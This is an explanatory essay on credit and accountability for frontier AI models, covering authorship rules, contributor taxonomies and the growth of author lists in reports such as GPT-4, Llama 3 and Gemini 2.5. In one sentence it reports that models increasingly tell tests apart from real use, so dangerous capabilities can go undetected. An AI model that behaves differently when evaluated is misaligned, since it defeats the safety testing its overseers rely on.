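# Team size, credit and accountability for safety in frontier AI models

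## What is the difference between being credited and being accountable?

When OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in March 2023, it also published the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes several pages of credits listing who worked on the model and in what role. The credits name a "Launch safety lead" and a "Release program management lead", but they don't say who approved the launch. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and five colleagues are listed under "Additional contributions" without roles. An outsider can find out who led the work on usage policy or hardware correctness, but not whom to ask why OpenAI judged the model fit to release.

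This broke no rule, and OpenAI may not have seen it as an omission. Credits record work, and a company may well regard approving a launch as its own act rather than one employee's contribution. But readers can easily mistake a list of hundreds of names for a list of the people accountable for a model.

### From training to release

GPT-4 was a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A general-purpose model can draft a letter, write software and answer questions about chemistry, while older AI programs mostly did a single job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of such a model into six stages.

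Developers and data workers first collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and other material. The model learns general patterns from this material during pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, staff refine the model by rewarding good outputs, penalising bad ones and running tests, and they repeat the cycle until the model meets their specification. The developer then combines the model with other components, such as a chat window, web search and a filter that blocks harmful requests, to make a usable product. It deploys and releases the product, then monitors and updates it for as long as it is in use. The stages overlap in practice, and different companies sometimes carry out different ones.

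Safety work is not a separate stage in this scheme. A safety evaluation tests whether a model can or will do something harmful, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. In red teaming, testers try to make the model misbehave so that the developer finds faults before the public does. Developers do much of this testing between post-training and release, and some of it after release. They consider the results when they decide whether to release the model to users, customers or the public. Many developers have also published a safety framework, a set of rules on which risks they test for, what they do at each level of risk and who decides. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, and that most such efforts remain voluntary.

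A technical report describes how a developer built a model and how well the model performs, and it often lists the contributors. A system card covers the model's safety tests, risks and safeguards, and usually appears on the day of release.

A company can still be revising its public explanation of a model after releasing it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In OpenAI's tests, the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks reached "Critical", a threshold in the company's safety framework. OpenAI then strengthened its protections against that use and released the model on September 3, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day. A limited set of organisations got access first, with ChatGPT's paying users to follow within days, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is also dated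 September 3, but OpenAI revised it six days later to explain some of its evaluations better and to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

Developers also use models inside their own companies, and Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders know especially little about this use. A release decision here means a decision to give people outside the company access to a model, and the company may already be using the model by then.

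### Credit, responsibility, accountability and liability

Credit is public recognition that someone contributed to a piece of work. It looks backward, and it costs the person who receives it nothing.

Responsibility for a task is the duty to do it. Someone assigns the duty, usually in advance, and the person who holds it can do the task well, badly or not at all. Everyday English also uses "responsibility" for blame and for being in charge. To avoid confusion, the word here means only the duty, except in quotations and descriptions of other people's rules.

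Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body both to explain a decision and to bear consequences for it. A spokesperson who explains a launch but risks nothing is not accountable for it, and neither is an employee whom the company fires without anyone asking for an explanation.

Legal liability is an obligation that the law will enforce, typically to pay compensation or a fine. Courts and regulators decide who is liable, regardless of how the company assigns roles.

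Being credited can be very different from being accountable, as a hypothetical case shows. A company is about to release a model, and one of its evaluators must check that the model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. The model refuses every time in English. It would have complied in Hungarian, but the evaluator does not test that language. A manager reads the clean result and approves the release. Months later a user gets the instructions, people are hurt, and their families sue the company.

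The evaluator was responsible for the test and is credited for it as one of sixty names under "safety evaluations" in the technical report. The manager is accountable for the release, so they now have to explain to the company's directors why testing in one language was enough, and they could lose their job. The manager's name may not appear in the credits. The company would bear any liability the court finds.

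Small changes to the story can change who holds each of the four. If the manager had told the evaluator to skip other languages to meet a launch date, the evaluator did the task as assigned and the manager has much more to explain. If the company settles out of court, the victims get their money, but possibly nobody explains anything, and then there is no accountability. The evaluator might also have done everything properly and still missed the fault, since Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. A lone programmer who builds, tests and publishes a small model holds all four, which is perhaps why the distinction seems pedantic until a team gets large.

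### What authorship commits a scientist to

In scientific publishing, credit and accountability are supposed to come together. The best-known statement of the idea is from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which has issued guidance to journals and researchers since 1979. In ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, the committee recommends that a person count as an author only on meeting all four of these conditions:

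1. a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data;
2. drafting the paper, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content;
3. final approval of the version to be published;
4. agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work, by ensuring that questions about the accuracy or integrity of any part are properly investigated and resolved.

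The committee added the fourth condition in 2013 because some authors, when asked about possible misconduct in their papers, had answered that they took no part in that portion of the study and that the inquirer should ask someone else. Under the new rule, ICMJE (2013) explained, anyone who signs a paper as an author is accountable for any problems later found in it, including those in parts that other people wrote. In the committee's example, a clinician who helps design a study and cares for its patients need not redo the statistics, but should have full confidence in the colleague who did them and must help settle any later questions about them.

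The duty is fairly limited. It requires an author to see that questions get answered but sets no penalty for failing to do so. Any consequences come from elsewhere, such as a journal that retracts the paper or a university that disciplines the researcher. ICMJE's accountability therefore covers the part of the definition above about explaining much better than the part about bearing consequences.

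People who do not meet all four of ICMJE's conditions for authorship belong in the acknowledgements, with a note of what they did. Raising money, general supervision of the group or editing the prose is not enough to make someone an author. ICMJE also advises editors to require written permission from everyone acknowledged, because readers may take an acknowledgement as an endorsement. OpenAI addressed the same concern in the GPT-4 credits when it thanked outside red teamers by name and added that taking part did not mean endorsing its deployment plans. Under ICMJE's rules, chatbots cannot be authors, however much of the text they produce, because they cannot be responsible for the work. ICMJE expanded its guidance on AI in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026).

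A list of authors, even one that follows all these rules, tells a reader little about who did what. The Contributor Role Taxonomy, or CRediT, exists to fill that gap. It is a standard list of 14 roles that a journal can attach to the names on a paper:

- conceptualization, methodology, investigation and formal analysis;
- data curation, software, validation and visualization;
- resources, funding acquisition, supervision and project administration;
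- writing the original draft, and reviewing and editing it.

CRediT became a formal American standard in 2022. NISO, the standards body that maintains it, lists accountability among the possible uses of contributor information on its home page, *Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT)*. In *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, Bianchini and Coroama (2026) used the CRediT statements of 117,211 papers in the journal *PLOS ONE* to trace how scientific teams divide their labour. They found that after the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers took on a narrower range of tasks, with less overlap between colleagues. If that is right, fewer co-authors have first-hand knowledge of any given part of a paper, which makes ICMJE's fourth condition harder to honour.

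But CRediT records the work people did. NISO's *CRediT role descriptors* states that the scheme is "not designed to determine authorship". The role closest to safety testing is validation, which means verifying that results can be reproduced. The role closest to management is supervision, which means overseeing and leading the planning and execution of research. None of the 14 roles is for approving the result. A developer could apply CRediT carefully to everyone who worked on a model and still leave the question about GPT-4's launch unanswered.

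### Papers with thousands of authors

All these rules become harder to apply as teams grow. Petersen, Pavlidis and Semendeferi (2014), in *A quantitative perspective on ethics in large team science*, found that the share of single-author papers in the *New England Journal of Medicine* fell from 21% in 1958–1962 to 7% in 2008–2012, while reports of large clinical trials can have more than 700 authors. They argue that in large teams it is difficult to allocate credit or assign blame after the fact. The difficulty of assigning blame is an example of what ethicists call the problem of many hands.

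In 2001, the information scientist Blaise Cronin coined the term "hyperauthorship" for papers with very many authors. Davenport and Cronin (2001), in *Who dunnit?*, speak of "scores or even hundreds". In *Hyperauthorship*, Cronin (2001) compared two models. In the "standard model", authors have written the paper and answer for it. In the "radical model", which some people in biomedicine had proposed, journals would replace authors with a list of contributors and an unambiguous record of what each one did. CRediT made part of this change by adding the roles while keeping the authors.

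Physics papers have the longest author lists. In 2015 two groups of experimenters at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, published a joint measurement of the mass of the Higgs boson with 5,154 authors. *From Lone Genius to Wisdom of the Crowd* (American Institute of Physics, 2019) points out that such papers list authors alphabetically, so people cite the 2012 discovery of the particle under the name of G. Aad, then a relatively junior physicist. The institute also asks who is accountable for a mistake in such a paper, but doesn't answer. ICMJE, which writes for medicine, says that every named author should have full confidence in the work of all the others, even in a large group. A group of 5,154 people can hardly know all of each other's work personally, so presumably they have to trust the collaboration's internal checks, which then do the job that the rule gives to the authors.

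In 2024, *AI Hyperauthorship*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, applied Cronin's word "hyperauthorship" to AI. Its writer had followed a reference to the report on Llama 3, a model from Meta, and found 533 names.

### Why company reports are different

None of these rules binds a company's technical report. ICMJE's recommendations are for journals, and a developer that publishes on its own website or on a preprint server doesn't need a journal editor's approval. It can use CRediT if it wants to. The developer alone decides whether to list anyone and, if so, whom, in what order and under what headings.

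OpenAI asked readers to cite the GPT-4 report as "OpenAI (2023)", which makes the company a collective author, named in place of individuals. ICMJE permits group authors but expects the group to identify which members take responsibility for the work as authors, which OpenAI did not do. The report did list contributions under much finer headings than CRediT's, including one for "training run babysitting", although the American Institute of Physics had thought such a statement impractical for collaborations of hundreds. This was an odd mixture by scientific standards, because OpenAI adopted most of the radical model, which is good at recording contributions, but left out the standard model's way of identifying who answers for the whole work.

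A project can credit many contributors and still hold one person accountable. More than 100 experts guided the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a document for governments on the capabilities and risks of AI. Its front matter lists them by role, such as lead writer, chapter lead, core writer or adviser, much as a technical report might. A disclaimer states that the chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, "has ultimate responsibility for it", but that the text does not necessarily represent his views. Readers should therefore take complaints to Bengio, even about a passage he disagrees with. However, a report is simpler to answer for than a model, and the disclaimer does not specify what would happen to Bengio if the report were badly wrong.

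## How many people are credited with a frontier model, and how fast has the number grown?

More than 100 people contributed to the expert report that Bengio is responsible for. Contributor lists for frontier models initially had far fewer names, and some now have far more.

Four people wrote the paper on OpenAI's first GPT model in June 2018: Alec Radford, Karthik Narasimhan, Tim Salimans and Ilya Sutskever. The GPT-2 paper, eight months later, had six authors. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, had 31, and Google's PaLM paper had 67 in 2022. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* names 279 people. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao et al., 2025), a report on a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, lists 168 authors. The longest list is in Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), with 3,295 names by the widely reported count.

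| Model | Developer | Date of report | People named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | OpenAI | June 2018 | 4 |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 6 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 31 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 67 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 279 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | July 2024 | 533 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 168 |
| Gemini 2.5 | Google | July 2025 | 3,295 |

All eight models are old by the standards of late 2026, but developers have kept publishing long author lists since then. *Seed1.8 Model Card* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which describes a ByteDance model, lists its authors alphabetically by first name, with more than 90 before the letter L. Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (July 2026) also credits its authors individually.

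Counting names is mostly easy, but two careful counts for GPT-4 can disagree. The server where OpenAI posted the report lists "OpenAI and 279 other authors", which makes 280 if a company counts as an author. OpenAI also changed the list after release. The latest version dates from March 2024, a year after the launch, and has a comment about an "updated authors list". Llama 3's total combines 222 core contributors, who had worked on the project for most of its duration, and 311 others, according to Language Log's count.

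### The growth rate

To compare lists of different dates, divide the later count by the earlier one and spread the result over the years between them:

annual growth factor = (later count ÷ earlier count)^(1 ÷ years)

The number of people credited rose ninefold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, from 31 to 279, in 2.8 years. That is about 2.2-fold a year, or a doubling in a little under eleven months. This growth rate is probably the most useful single figure, because both lists come from the same company and cover successive models in the same series. Eighteen people appear on both lists, so 261 of the GPT-4 names are new.

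Still, that estimate is based on only two data points. If OpenAI's lists had kept growing at that pace, the list for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 would have had more than 4,000 names. The estimate also depends heavily on which later model one picks, as the next table shows. Every row starts from GPT-3's 31 authors.

| Later list | Count | Years after GPT-3 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 279 | 2.8 | 2.2-fold |
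| Llama 3, everyone | 533 | 4.2 | 2.0-fold |
| Llama 3, core contributors only | 222 | 4.2 | 1.6-fold |
| Gemini 2.5 | 3,295 | 5.1 | 2.5-fold |
| Kimi K2 | 168 | 5.2 | 1.4-fold |

Only the GPT-4 row makes a comparison within one company. In the other rows, the growth rate also reflects differences between companies and in how they decide whom to credit. At Google, the number of people credited grew even faster, 3.3-fold a year from PaLM to Gemini 2.5, but some of that growth came from the 2023 merger of its two main AI labs.

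### Shorter lists, and no lists

Gemini 2.5 credits about twenty times as many people as Kimi K2, which appeared in the same month. Kimi K2 also credits far fewer people than GPT-4 did more than two years earlier. Even so, Moonshot was not a minor lab, nor was Kimi K2 a minor model. In the company's own tests a year later, Kimi K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest closed models in the comparison, but beat the rest. A developer can therefore be near the frontier without thousands of contributors, or at least without naming them.

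Some developers don't name individual contributors. Anthropic's March 2024 model card for Claude 3, for example, lists only the company as its author. The table leaves out such models because the size of their teams is unknown. The growth rates above therefore cover only developers that publish names, and these may well credit people more generously than other developers do.

As with GPT-4, a paper with a collective author can still name individual contributors. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists the company as its author and credits people at the end. So does OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models that anyone can download.

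### Team size in the rest of AI research

Two studies from 2026 suggest that the growth in author lists for frontier models needs an explanation beyond any general trend across AI papers.

Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) collected about 127,000 AI preprints (papers posted online before or without journal review) from 2021 to 2025. They counted each paper's distinct authors and used a language model to sort the papers by the authors' employers. "Mixed" papers have at least one author from a university and one from a company.

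| Type of paper | Mean authors, 2021 | Mean authors, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.38 | 5.55 | +27% |
| Academic | 3.84 | 4.77 | +24% |
| Industry | 4.63 | 7.73 | +67% |
| Mixed | 5.70 | 7.01 | +23% |

Teams grew slowly in every group, by about 6% a year overall and by only about 14% a year even on industry papers. The number of people OpenAI credited grew much faster, by about 120% a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

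The industry figure is also less reliable than it looks. The 2025 figure is based on 2,594 papers and is lower than the 2024 figure of 8.04. The published standard errors imply that the standard deviation, a measure of how widely team sizes vary, rose from about 3 authors in 2021 to about 24 in 2025. With a mean below 8, that can only happen if a few papers have very long author lists. Those papers pull up the average, so the number of authors on a typical industry paper may hardly have changed.

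The sorting is also incomplete, because Maganur and Kejriwal could not establish the employers behind 37% of the 2025 papers. They checked 50 such papers by hand for each year and reassigned the rest in the proportions they found. The industry mean still rises after this adjustment, from 4.48 to 6.95, but the 55% gain is somewhat smaller than it was without it.

None of this data includes a case like Gemini 2.5, because one paper with 3,295 authors would have made the spread across all 44,832 papers from 2025 much larger than Maganur and Kejriwal report. Their averages describe ordinary research, so they are a good baseline to compare frontier models against but poor evidence about frontier models themselves.

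Cao and Li (2026), in *Constructing BERT Models*, asked whether teams grow as a single technology matures. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018, and other researchers have since adapted it for finance, medicine and many other fields. Cao and Li used citations to measure how far each of 4,208 papers on BERT and its descendants stands from the original. They call this distance the paper's generation, and it ranges from 0 to almost 15. They then estimated how the number of authors changes with generation, controlling for year of publication, field, venue and several other factors. Without the control for year, a general rise in team size could have been mistaken for an effect of the technology.

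Later generations had more authors. Cao and Li report a difference of 0.31 authors between the earliest and the latest, but they seem to have misread their own result. Their statistical model for author counts uses a logarithmic scale, on which 0.31 means about 37% more authors, or one or two extra people for a typical team of four. Read the same way, their results show that papers with a company author had about 27% more authors than those without. The number of countries involved did not change measurably with generation.

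Even the corrected effect is small next to a ninefold rise. The largest team in the BERT sample had 27 members, fewer than GPT-3's. Most papers in the sample start from a model that somebody else has already trained, and a few people can do this work with modest equipment. Poleg's *Authors per AI Research Paper*, which covers 1990 to 2025, also finds larger teams now than three decades ago, but it counts AI research articles of every kind, and very few of those describe a frontier model.

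### Why the lists got longer

Model size explains little of the growth in the number of people credited. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. GPT-3 had 175 billion, 117 times as many, but its paper listed only five times as many authors. A larger model mainly needs more chips and data, and software can handle most of the extra volume.

New kinds of work matter more to the growth. GPT-3's author list already included people who weren't researchers. A press sheet with the same title as OpenAI's paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, describes the job of each of the 31 authors. Four worked in policy and four on the company's supercomputers. GPT-4's credits have much finer headings, which reflect how many more specialities OpenAI needed by then.

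Data work has since grown into a large operation. *K2-Horizon* (November 2026), a report on a family of open-source models, credits people by workstream. It lists 35 different people across its three training-data workstreams, which is more than the total number of authors on the GPT-3 paper.

Each new medium brings more work as well. GPT-3 handled only text, while GPT-4o also takes in images, audio and video, and can speak. OpenAI worked with voice actors to create a set of permitted voices. In rare cases, testers had heard the model imitate the user's voice, a problem text models don't have, so OpenAI built a separate program to cut the model off if it used any voice outside the set. It also recruited more than 100 outside red teamers, who between them spoke 45 languages.

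Some reports cover several products at once. *Gemini 2.5* describes four models: 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash and the earlier 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite. Dividing its 3,295 names by four gives about 820 people per model, although many of them presumably worked on more than one. That is still three times as many as on GPT-4's list. By contrast, Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, and their paper lists 31 authors. Extra models seem to add names when each is a product with its own engineers and customers, but not when they are one design at different scales.

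The last cause, and the hardest to measure, is that developers have become more generous with credit. OpenAI's press sheet attributes GPT-3 to the 31 authors "and many others at OpenAI and elsewhere who provided support". Some of those others would probably have been listed under the rules OpenAI later used for GPT-4. If 31 of them had been, the growth from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would drop from 2.2-fold to 1.7-fold a year. The choice of rule alone can change a count substantially. If Meta had credited only the core contributors to Llama 3, its list would be 58% shorter.

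All of these causes probably contributed, but the published lists don't show how much each one did. It seems safe to say that teams grew, since crediting rules alone can hardly explain a rise from 31 names to 279, let alone to 3,295, and much of the newly credited work did not exist in 2020. But the number of names probably grew faster than the number of people doing the work.

### What a count of names cannot measure

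Adding up the names under each heading counts some people more than once. *K2-Horizon* lists 35 people in 58 entries across its three data workstreams, because seven worked on all three and nine on two. OpenAI reports four phases of red teaming for GPT-4o, with 10, 30, 65 and 65 participants. These add up to 170, but OpenAI gives the total as "more than 100", so many testers presumably took part in more than one phase.

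A name also doesn't always identify one person. The list for Seed1.8 includes Aoxue Zhang twice and Di Wu twice. These could be colleagues who share a name, or they could be errors. Gao and colleagues also note that some of the names are internal company aliases. Citations make this worse by shortening first names to initials. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) cites Kimi K3 with two authors listed as "Zhou, R." and three as "Zhu, Y." Someone with a question for one of them would have to go back to the original list.

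A count also gives the same weight to someone who spent three years on a model as to someone who spent three weeks. Poleg warns that his author counts do not measure productivity or the size of anyone's contribution, and that applies even more to a list of thousands. The count also leaves out work done by AI systems.

Comparing each list with the number of people the company employs would not reliably show whether a distinct team built the model, because the two groups overlap only in part. Jared Kaplan, one of GPT-3's authors, was a professor at Johns Hopkins University and a consultant to OpenAI, and Melanie Subbiah, another author, had left for a doctorate by the time the press sheet appeared. The "many others" who helped included OpenAI staff who were not authors. A ratio of names to employees would include outsiders in the numerator and people who had nothing to do with the model in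 the denominator.

Developers also reuse earlier work, and one model's credits can leave out the people who did it. For gpt-oss, OpenAI removed hazardous material from the training data with filters it had built for GPT-4o, and refined the models with techniques similar to those used for an earlier model, o3. If one of those filters had let through a recipe for a pathogen, the person best able to explain why might be credited on GPT-4o but not on gpt-oss. A short list may therefore reflect either a small team or heavy reuse of earlier work.

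The length of a credit list affects how much an outsider can learn about each person. OpenAI's press sheet for GPT-3 describes each author's job in about 15 words, which is enough to work out who to ask about misuse and who to ask about the supercomputer. Describing everyone credited on Gemini 2.5 in the same detail would take close to 50,000 words.

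## By what rules are contributors counted, ordered and left out?

Google listed the names under the heading "Contributors" without giving anyone's role. Other developers have given more detail, but each set its own rules for whom to list, in what order and how to describe them.

### Time on the project

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) defines core contributors as people who worked on the model for at least two thirds of the project's runtime, and contributors as those who worked on it for at least one fifth. In a 15-month project, the thresholds would be ten months and three months. The paper therefore supports a count of either 222 or 533 people, depending on which threshold is used.

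Managers can check a rule like this against staff records, and nobody has to argue about whose idea mattered most. However, it measures only time spent on the project. In the 15-month example, someone who spent ten months on a minor tool would be a core contributor, while a specialist who arrived for the last ten weeks and found a serious flaw would not be listed at all. Since much safety testing happens late in a project, a time threshold may well exclude more testers than builders. The definition also leaves open how to treat someone who worked on the model half-time from start to finish.

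A year earlier, Meta had sorted people by their position in the project. *Llama 2* (Cucurull, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) lists 7 people under science and engineering leadership, 6 under technical and management leadership, 28 core contributors and 27 contributors. It separately thanks two executives, including Ahmad Al-Dahle. The Llama 3 list places Al-Dahle alphabetically among the core contributors, along with Angela Fan and Aurelien Rodriguez, who had both been in the Llama 2 leadership. Under the new rule, the list shows how long people worked on the model but no longer shows who led the work.

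### Importance to the project

Other developers judge how much each person mattered. *Imagen 3* (Baldridge, Bauer and colleagues, 2024), a report on Google's image generator, defines a core contributor as someone who had "significant impact throughout the project". It defines a contributor, almost circularly, as someone who was partially involved and "had contributions to the project", and an advisor as someone who gave guidance and expertise. Outsiders cannot check whether people fit these definitions, but Google at least published them, and it published none for Gemini 2.5 a year later.

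*Olmo 3* (Bhagia, Rangapur and colleagues, 2025), a report on open models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, gives a more usable rule. Authors are people who contributed directly to the models, related artifacts or the release. Core contributors are those whose work was sustained, significant and critical to the project's success. The report also groups authors by their main roles, and some people have several. Kyle Lo and Luca Soldaini, for example, appear under both model architecture and training data. Bhagia and colleagues warn that the roles are approximate because people often worked across formal teams.

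The word "direct" matters most in this rule, because an engineer who cleaned the training data counts as a contributor but the recruiter who hired that engineer presumably does not.

### Roles: the GPT-4 credits

OpenAI described people's roles in much more detail for GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* divides its credits into six technical areas and a part for additional contributions. Each area first lists its core contributors, each with a title or a short job description, and then lists names under particular tasks. There are 61 of these task lists, ranging from "Long context kernels" (one person) to "OpenAI adversarial testers" (more than 60). The table counts every appearance of a name, so one person can account for several entries.

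| Part of the credits | Core contributor entries | All entries |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 18 | 125 |
| Long context (handling long texts) | 4 | 12 |
| Vision | 14 | 67 |
| Reinforcement learning and alignment | 23 | 181 |
| Evaluation and analysis | 14 | 257 |
| Deployment | 19 | 89 |
| Additional contributions | 0 | 86 |
| Total | 92 | 817 |

A blog post from the week of the launch, Learning-AI's *Glimpse into OpenAI Org from GPT4* (2023), gives 815 entries for 284 people, or 2.87 each. The difference of two entries arises because Shyamal Anadkat and Daniel Kokotajlo each appear twice in the list of adversarial testers, and counting them once gives 815. The figure of 284 is probably a little high, because five people appear under more than one spelling, including Michael Pokorny, who appears under three. Merging the spellings would raise the average only slightly, to about 2.9.

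Individual counts vary widely around that average. Raul Puri appears in ten places, under headings as different as vision architecture, safety evaluation and the systems that serve the model to users, while many others appear only once.

The number of entries is a poor measure of effort. Learning-AI concluded from the entries that OpenAI had invested heavily in evaluation, which accounts for nearly a third of them. But a quarter of the evaluation entries are for adversarial testers, some of whom may have spent only an afternoon trying to make the model misbehave. The count also depends on how finely OpenAI divided the work, and it gave evaluation 18 task lists but long context only two.

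The titles in the GPT-4 credits are most precise for narrow jobs. Michael Petrov is the "Hardware correctness lead", so a question about faulty chips could go to him. A question about vision as a whole could go to any of six people, because the credits name four "overall vision co-leads", a "vision team lead" and a "vision team co-lead". Pretraining and reinforcement learning each have an "overall lead", but nobody has such a title for GPT-4 itself.

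OpenAI's report lists only David Farhi, who also managed the optimization team, under "Authorship & credit attribution". An employee who was left out would therefore have known whom to ask. Readers still could not tell whether the omission was a mistake, because the report does not give the rule for inclusion.

### "Everyone at OpenAI"

After the lists, OpenAI thanks every employee it has not named, including executive assistants, recruiters and finance staff, and concludes that "everyone at OpenAI has contributed to GPT-4". This is generous and, in a loose sense, true, because the researchers depended on other staff to pay salaries and run the office.

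Taken literally, though, the sentence makes "contributor" another word for "employee". If everyone at the company contributed, then learning that someone contributed to GPT-4 tells us only where they worked, not what they did. A recruiter who never saw the model could claim to have contributed as truthfully as the engineer who kept the training run going.

The sentence does no harm here because 61 specific lists come before it. In a report without such lists, it would be the only information about who did what. It also doesn't help anyone trace a fault, because it refers to every employee.

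### Lists without roles

OpenAI dropped the roles for its open models two years later. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 124 people alphabetically by surname and does not describe what any of them did for gpt-oss. Sandhini Agarwal, who was launch safety lead and system card co-lead on GPT-4, therefore comes first, and Sam Altman comes fourth.

Alphabetical order is easy to search, and readers who know about it won't mistake it for a ranking, but it puts the same people at the top every time. Apple (2025) avoided this in its report on the models behind Apple Intelligence by thanking contributors "in random order". This is arguably fairer, because everyone has the same chance of coming first, but a reader looking for one person among hundreds has to search the whole list. Neither order shows what each person did.

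An author list can also show who has changed affiliation since doing the work. SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a large language model that the South Korean phone company built in about four months with government funding, marks these authors with an asterisk. Ten of the 60 names have one, including four of the 25 core contributors. Most of the ten have presumably left the company. This matters to anyone with a question about the model, because former employees may no longer have access to the records or permission to discuss them. The GPT-4 credits have no such mark.

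### Which names get cited

Other people's citations can single out one contributor even when the developer tried to avoid it. SK Telecom's report cites the GPT-4 report as "Achiam et al., 2023", although OpenAI had asked for "OpenAI (2023)". Josh Achiam comes first alphabetically, but appears in the credits in three task lists and has no lead title. Readers used to AI papers, where the first author is usually the main contributor, could easily assume that Achiam led the project. Alphabetical order had the same effect for G. Aad, the first name on a paper about the Higgs boson.

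SK Telecom cites the Llama 3 paper as Dubey and colleagues, while Google's Gemini 2.5 report cites it as Grattafiori and colleagues. Meta sorted the paper's author list by first name, which puts Aaron Grattafiori before Abhimanyu Dubey. References from 2024, including one that Language Log reproduced, begin with Dubey, so Meta presumably added Grattafiori in a later version.

Some developers name a team as the author and list the people at the back. *GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026), from the Chinese company Z.ai and Tsinghua University, has "GLM-5V-Turbo Team" on its title page and lists the individuals in a later section. This gives anyone citing the paper an obvious name to use, but readers who see only the citation can't tell which people did the work.

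Google turned the order of names into a joke. The first initials of the first 43 people listed in *Gemini 2.5* spell "Gemini models can think and get back to you in a flash", and Flash is also the name of one of the models. Gheorghe Comanici, Eric Bieber, Mike Schaekermann, Ice Pasupat, Noveen Sachdeva and Inderjit Dhillon make up "Gemini". David Ha, a machine learning researcher, noticed the message, according to an Ars Technica story relayed in Slashdot's *Google Hides Secret Message In Name List of 3,295 AI Researchers*.

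The order of those 43 names therefore doesn't show who contributed most. Google could have picked 43 leading contributors with initials that fit the message, but readers can't tell whether it did. The first person listed needed a first name beginning with G. That place went to Comanici, and other papers now cite the work as "Comanici et al., 2025". Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, is listed without a title about ten names after the message ends. Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind when the report came out, appears much further down, also without a title.

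### Does recognition follow the work?

These rules matter largely because readers don't reliably give credit to the right people. The best evidence of this comes from academic science. Yang, Ginther and Wu (2025), in *Large Teams Overshadow Individual Recognition*, compared how much work each co-author of a paper did with how much recognition each received.

Yang and colleagues estimated each author's share of the work from the source files of 1.6 million papers written in LaTeX, a typesetting system popular in mathematics, physics and computer science. Authors often define their own shorthand commands, called macros, and reuse them from paper to paper. When a paper contained a macro that one of its authors had used before, Yang and colleagues counted it as evidence of that author's work. In a 2011 paper by Huber and Lindner, for example, they found 8 macros from Huber and 40 from Lindner,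 so they assigned Huber one sixth of the work and Lindner five sixths. They checked the method against 469 authors' own statements of what they had contributed. The method was right 87% of the time when it identified someone as having helped write a paper, and it found 71% of the people who had helped.

To estimate recognition, they used an existing algorithm that first divides the credit for a paper equally among its co-authors, then shifts credit towards those who also wrote other papers often cited with it. For Nobel Prize-winning papers with several authors, this algorithm had given the most credit to the laureate in 81% of cases.

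Combining the two measures left 181,289 papers. First authors did 0.2% more work than last authors but received 8% less credit on papers with two authors, and did 42% more work but received 13% less credit on papers with six. Last authors tend to be older. Seniority, measured in years since first publication, predicted who received the most credit better than having done the most work did, and it brought more credit in larger teams. Junior scientists who are first authors in large teams therefore lose the most credit.

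The measures have weaknesses. Macros show who wrote up the paper, but other people may have run the experiment or written the code. The algorithm favours people with many related papers, so it produces part of the advantage of seniority itself. Yang and colleagues also report that team size has the largest negative effect on a person's chance of being the most credited author, but much of that effect is arithmetic. Only one person can come top, so the average chance falls from one in two in a pair to one in seven in a team of seven. The gap between work and credit is better evidence because it comes from comparing members of the same team.

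The study's figures for Nobel Prizes show a similar pattern over a century. The average number of authors on a prize-winning paper rose from 1.5 to 4.5, while the number of laureates per paper stayed near 1.1. The share of authors who went unrecognised thus rose from 27% to 76%. (The introduction to the study gives 36% and 89%, which do not fit these averages.)

It is unclear how far the results apply to frontier models, because the largest teams in the analysis had seven members. Alphabetical and random lists also have no meaningful first or last place, so the disadvantage of being listed first may disappear. The advantage of being well known probably remains, and could be larger, since someone who skims 3,295 names is likely to notice Hassabis and Brin and forget nearly everyone else. Yang and colleagues doubt that statements of who did what can solve this, because writing down a contribution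 does not make people remember it. Such statements are still useful to someone willing to look up the answer to a specific question.

### Who is missing

OpenAI's thanks to "everyone" cover only people inside the company. Labellers were among the people outside it who shaped GPT-4. They judge a model's answers so that the developer can train it to produce more of the kind they prefer. In one test, labellers compared answers to 5,214 prompts and preferred GPT-4's to those of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, 70.2% of the time. OpenAI also reports that vague instructions to labellers can cause unwanted behaviour in the finished model.

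The GPT-4 credits name a "human data lead", two product managers and an operations manager for human data, but have no list of the people who produced the data. If GPT-4 had learned a bad habit from unclear instructions, a labeller could have explained how they had understood those instructions, but an outsider could not have found a labeller's name in the credits.

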